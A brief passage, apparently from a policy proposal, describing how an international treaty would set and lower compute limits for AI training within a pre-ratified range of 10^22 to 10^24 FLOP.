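The original treaty should state how far each number can move. States that ratified a range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP for the main limit would consent in advance to any cut within it. By default, the limit would fall to a third of its level each year. It would fall faster if tests showed faster progress, and more slowly only if both great powers agreed. At the default rate, it would reach the bottom of the range in just over four years. If the research restrictions hadn't slowed progress by then, governments would have to decide whether to ratify a lower range and start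 inspecting much smaller computers.
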